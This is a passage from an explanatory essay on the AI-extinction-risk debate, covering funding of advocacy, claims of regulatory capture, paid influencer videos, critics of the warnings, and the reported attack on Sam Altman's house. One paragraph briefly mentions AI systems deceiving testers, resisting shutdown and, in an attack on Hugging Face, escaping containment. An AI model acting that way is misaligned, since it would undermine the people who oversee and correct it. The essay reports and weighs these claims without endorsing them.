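Outside funding for congressional fellows is not unusual, though, and American scientific societies have paid for them since the 1970s. A fellow who knows about AI can help an office that would otherwise rely on company lobbyists. The claim that the network "took over Washington" also looks exaggerated, since two and a half years later few members of Congress had taken much interest in the risk of losing control of AI. Still, fellows could have shaped the details of a bill without persuading any member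 to worry about that risk.

Some campaigners had the opposite complaint. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. According to a reader comment under *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, says many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because these could reduce their influence. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. If they are right, donors' ties to the industry have made the message milder.

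### Do the warnings help AI companies?

Critics have suspected a commercial motive since the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Fortune (2023) noted that the statement did not commit the executives who signed it to anything. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

The Malones argue that Anthropic can afford licences, compulsory evaluations, security programmes and lawyers, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. A government could therefore protect the largest companies from competition without banning anyone, which economists call regulatory capture.

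Alexander answers the charge about motives by pointing out that in 2013 Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology, so he can't have invented the danger to sell a product. But the Malones accept that someone can be sincere and still have a financial interest. A company head who has worried about AI for 13 years may sincerely prefer the safety rule that also costs a competitor more.

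The behaviour of employees is also hard to explain as marketing. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own staff from voicing it. He also notes that the most worried employees often feel they must resign before speaking. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. In his thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers use milder language with the press than in private.

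Staff have some freedom to speak, since two Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs. An employee's sincerity makes it very unlikely that the whole alarm is an advertising campaign, though it doesn't reveal what management wants.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what regulation they want. OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future, which has spent heavily against candidates who favour strict state laws. Someone who wanted heavy regulation as a barrier to competitors would be unlikely to do that. *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (Axios, 2025) reports that Build American AI, an offshoot of the same network, campaigns for federal rules instead of state ones. A light national law that overrides stricter state laws could suit a large company, so opposing some rules doesn't prove that a company opposes all of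 them. The charge of regulatory capture is most plausible against Anthropic, which has paid for a campaign in favour of regulation.

It makes more sense to judge each proposal by whom it would burden. ControlAI's proposed British licence would apply only to very large models, so it would spare most small developers. A ban on superintelligence would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than almost anyone else. Compulsory audits for every developer, including small ones, would be much closer to what the critics fear.

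### Paid videos on both sides

ControlAI has good reason to pay other people to make videos. By April 2026, the 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had a little over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

Hank Green, who made the sponsored post for SciShow, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted viewers to encounter a variety of views, and on his personal channel he has published unpaid interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A sponsored video is therefore not good evidence that its presenter shares the sponsor's beliefs.

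Sponsors can also help to write the script. Rational Animations discloses this in *RA x ControlAI video*, its announcement of a film about ever more capable AI. One of its writers worked on the script with Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, and the group gave extensive feedback over several drafts. The film adapts *The Compendium*, which is also the source of García Martínez's phrase about AI being grown.

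Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who makes popular science videos, said in September 2026 that she had refused a sponsor's offer that came with set sentences and references. Suggested references are defensible since they might prevent mistakes, but set sentences are harder to defend because viewers trust a presenter like Hossenfelder to speak for herself.

On the other side, Build American AI has reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays an investigation by WIRED magazine. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. In the second, marketing agencies offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese progress threatened jobs, privacy and national security. The agencies suggested scripts that creators could deliver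 while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused. Some posts were labelled as advertisements but didn't make clear who was paying.

A larger operation came to light in November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shortened links in posts on X to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks or other responses. It found at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably taken part. Many of the articles they promoted defended chip sales to China, attacked AI companies as "woke" or criticised "doomers". Only three took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, though one was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI.

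The evidence that someone paid for these posts is strong but indirect, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports no conclusive link to Nvidia, the chipmaker whose sales many of the posts defended. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, and nobody appears to have investigated paid posts by safety groups as thoroughly. The known cases suggest that those groups disclose more, but the comparison isn't fair until someone has investigated both sides equally.

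Disclosure rules offer viewers limited protection. The US Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse a product for money to say so clearly, where viewers will notice. But the Commission regulates commerce, and it is much less clear how far its rules cover a paid opinion about AI policy. YouTube also asks creators to declare paid promotion. Viewers who see an "ad" label learn that somebody paid, but they may still need to know who, and whether the sponsor approved the script.

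### What the warnings leave out

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and regretted it within days. "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously but not panic over. He concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison.

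One regretful signatory out of hundreds doesn't discredit the statement, and Hinton and Bengio have explained their fears at length. But García Martínez begins her briefings with the list of names, and politicians naturally assume that everyone on it believes AI could cause human extinction. Schneier agreed with three critics who guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a long way off, though nobody had asked all the signatories what they meant. A campaigner who uses the list should at least mention that the signatories disagree about how likely extinction is and how soon it might happen.

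Other researchers think the case itself is speculative. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, responded to the statement in a letter called *Existential Risk?*, saying that he respected some of the signatories but wanted a discussion of realistic risks. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument that critics can answer. Their title also implies that no evidence could count against the stories. A reader objected that it was unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in how the debate is settled.

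Both sides have a point. Nobody could observe human extinction and then revise the theory, but researchers can test several steps of the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face was evidence that AI agents can escape containment, but not that they could defeat humanity. An explainer that separates what has already happened from what its maker predicts would avoid much of this criticism.

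Coxon's thread drew a similar complaint. The journalist Taylor Lorenz told Fortune (2026) that he was "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. She expected the resulting anxiety to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who reports on AI for Puck News, added that Coxon had revealed no secret information about either company. Coxon didn't need secrets to argue his opinion about where the industry was heading, but without them his testimony is weaker evidence than a leaked document would have been.

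Coverage of the sceptics can also mislead. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but gave no figure. That may be true even if half of researchers see a 10 per cent chance of disaster at some point, because "imminent" is a much stronger claim. People who hear only one of these statements will get the wrong idea of what experts think.

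### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer. The man had written online about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. An account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

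Based on these reports, fear of extinction is a likely motive, but an arrest and a reported manifesto don't establish what he was thinking or what part the book played. Within two days, police also arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house. The two reportedly had no connection with him, and nothing indicated that they were worried about superintelligence.

The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's chat group over about two years, under a name taken from a fictional crusade against thinking machines. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Anyone can join the group, so posting there doesn't show that its organisers encouraged violence, and PauseAI's demand that governments halt AI development is lawful.

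Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". He has an interest in discrediting OpenAI's critics, but his concern isn't absurd. Someone who takes "everyone dies" literally might decide that hurting a few executives is justified to save billions of people. That person could understand the book's conclusion about the danger correctly and still draw a terrible conclusion about what to do.

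Shapira hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and an anonymous opponent, who had paid Yudkowsky $10,000 to take part. The opponent warned that the book's rhetoric could incite unstable people to harm researchers and their families. Yudkowsky answered that the chance of extinction was too high for him to stay silent.

If Yudkowsky sincerely believes in the danger, it's unreasonable to expect him to keep quiet because a stranger might commit a crime. Doctors and climate scientists also publish frightening conclusions. But people can phrase a warning carefully without hiding what they believe. They can say how uncertain they are, and explain that killing or frightening one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals.

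The attack also revealed anger that had little to do with extinction. AI safety campaigners quickly condemned it, but many people outside that community celebrated online, and one asked where to support the attacker's bail fund. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Transformer, says such people see AI executives as unaccountable billionaires. Transformer's writer suggests that the AI safety community issued its warnings before it had built a broad movement through which people could act politically. Such a movement might reduce violence by giving angry people something else to do, though a large one would also reach more unstable people.

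### Despair and party politics

A warning can also leave people feeling that nothing can be done. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* argued in 2023 that the public warnings described no specific path to extinction and so produced only general alarm, with no suggestion of how to respond. Coxon partly repeated this mistake by addressing his main request to other AI researchers and giving ordinary readers little to do.

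There is hardly any direct evidence on how often warnings about AI leave people feeling hopeless. Some viewers of alarming clips commented that they felt hopeless, whereas the Siliconversations video, which gave viewers something to do, prompted many emails to representatives. People who write comments or emails are not typical viewers, so neither case shows how most people react. A researcher could find out by showing participants a warning, with or without a practical suggestion, and then asking whether they think anyone can still prevent a catastrophe.

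Campaigners and their funders may also be making AI safety a partisan issue. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said the flood of money to opposing camps had polarised the field, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, as the Trump administration does. She thinks this makes it harder to deal with AI's effects on civil rights. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has called the campaigners a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics on the right can also point out, as the Malones do, that Barack Obama wants Democrats to make AI regulation a priority.

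The growing gap between the parties in Pew's surveys fits this account but doesn't show that funding caused the split. Voters in the two parties also differ less on what to do than on how worried they are. In David Shor's autumn polling, which Mowshowitz quotes, large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China.

Some campaigners have tried to keep AI safety bipartisan. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's communications head, boasted that both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The signatories don't all fear extinction, and they would still have much to argue about when turning the declaration's principles into law. But a Republican who opposes AI safety because it sounds like a Democratic cause may be more willing to listen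 to Bannon than to another video from a group funded by the same few donors.
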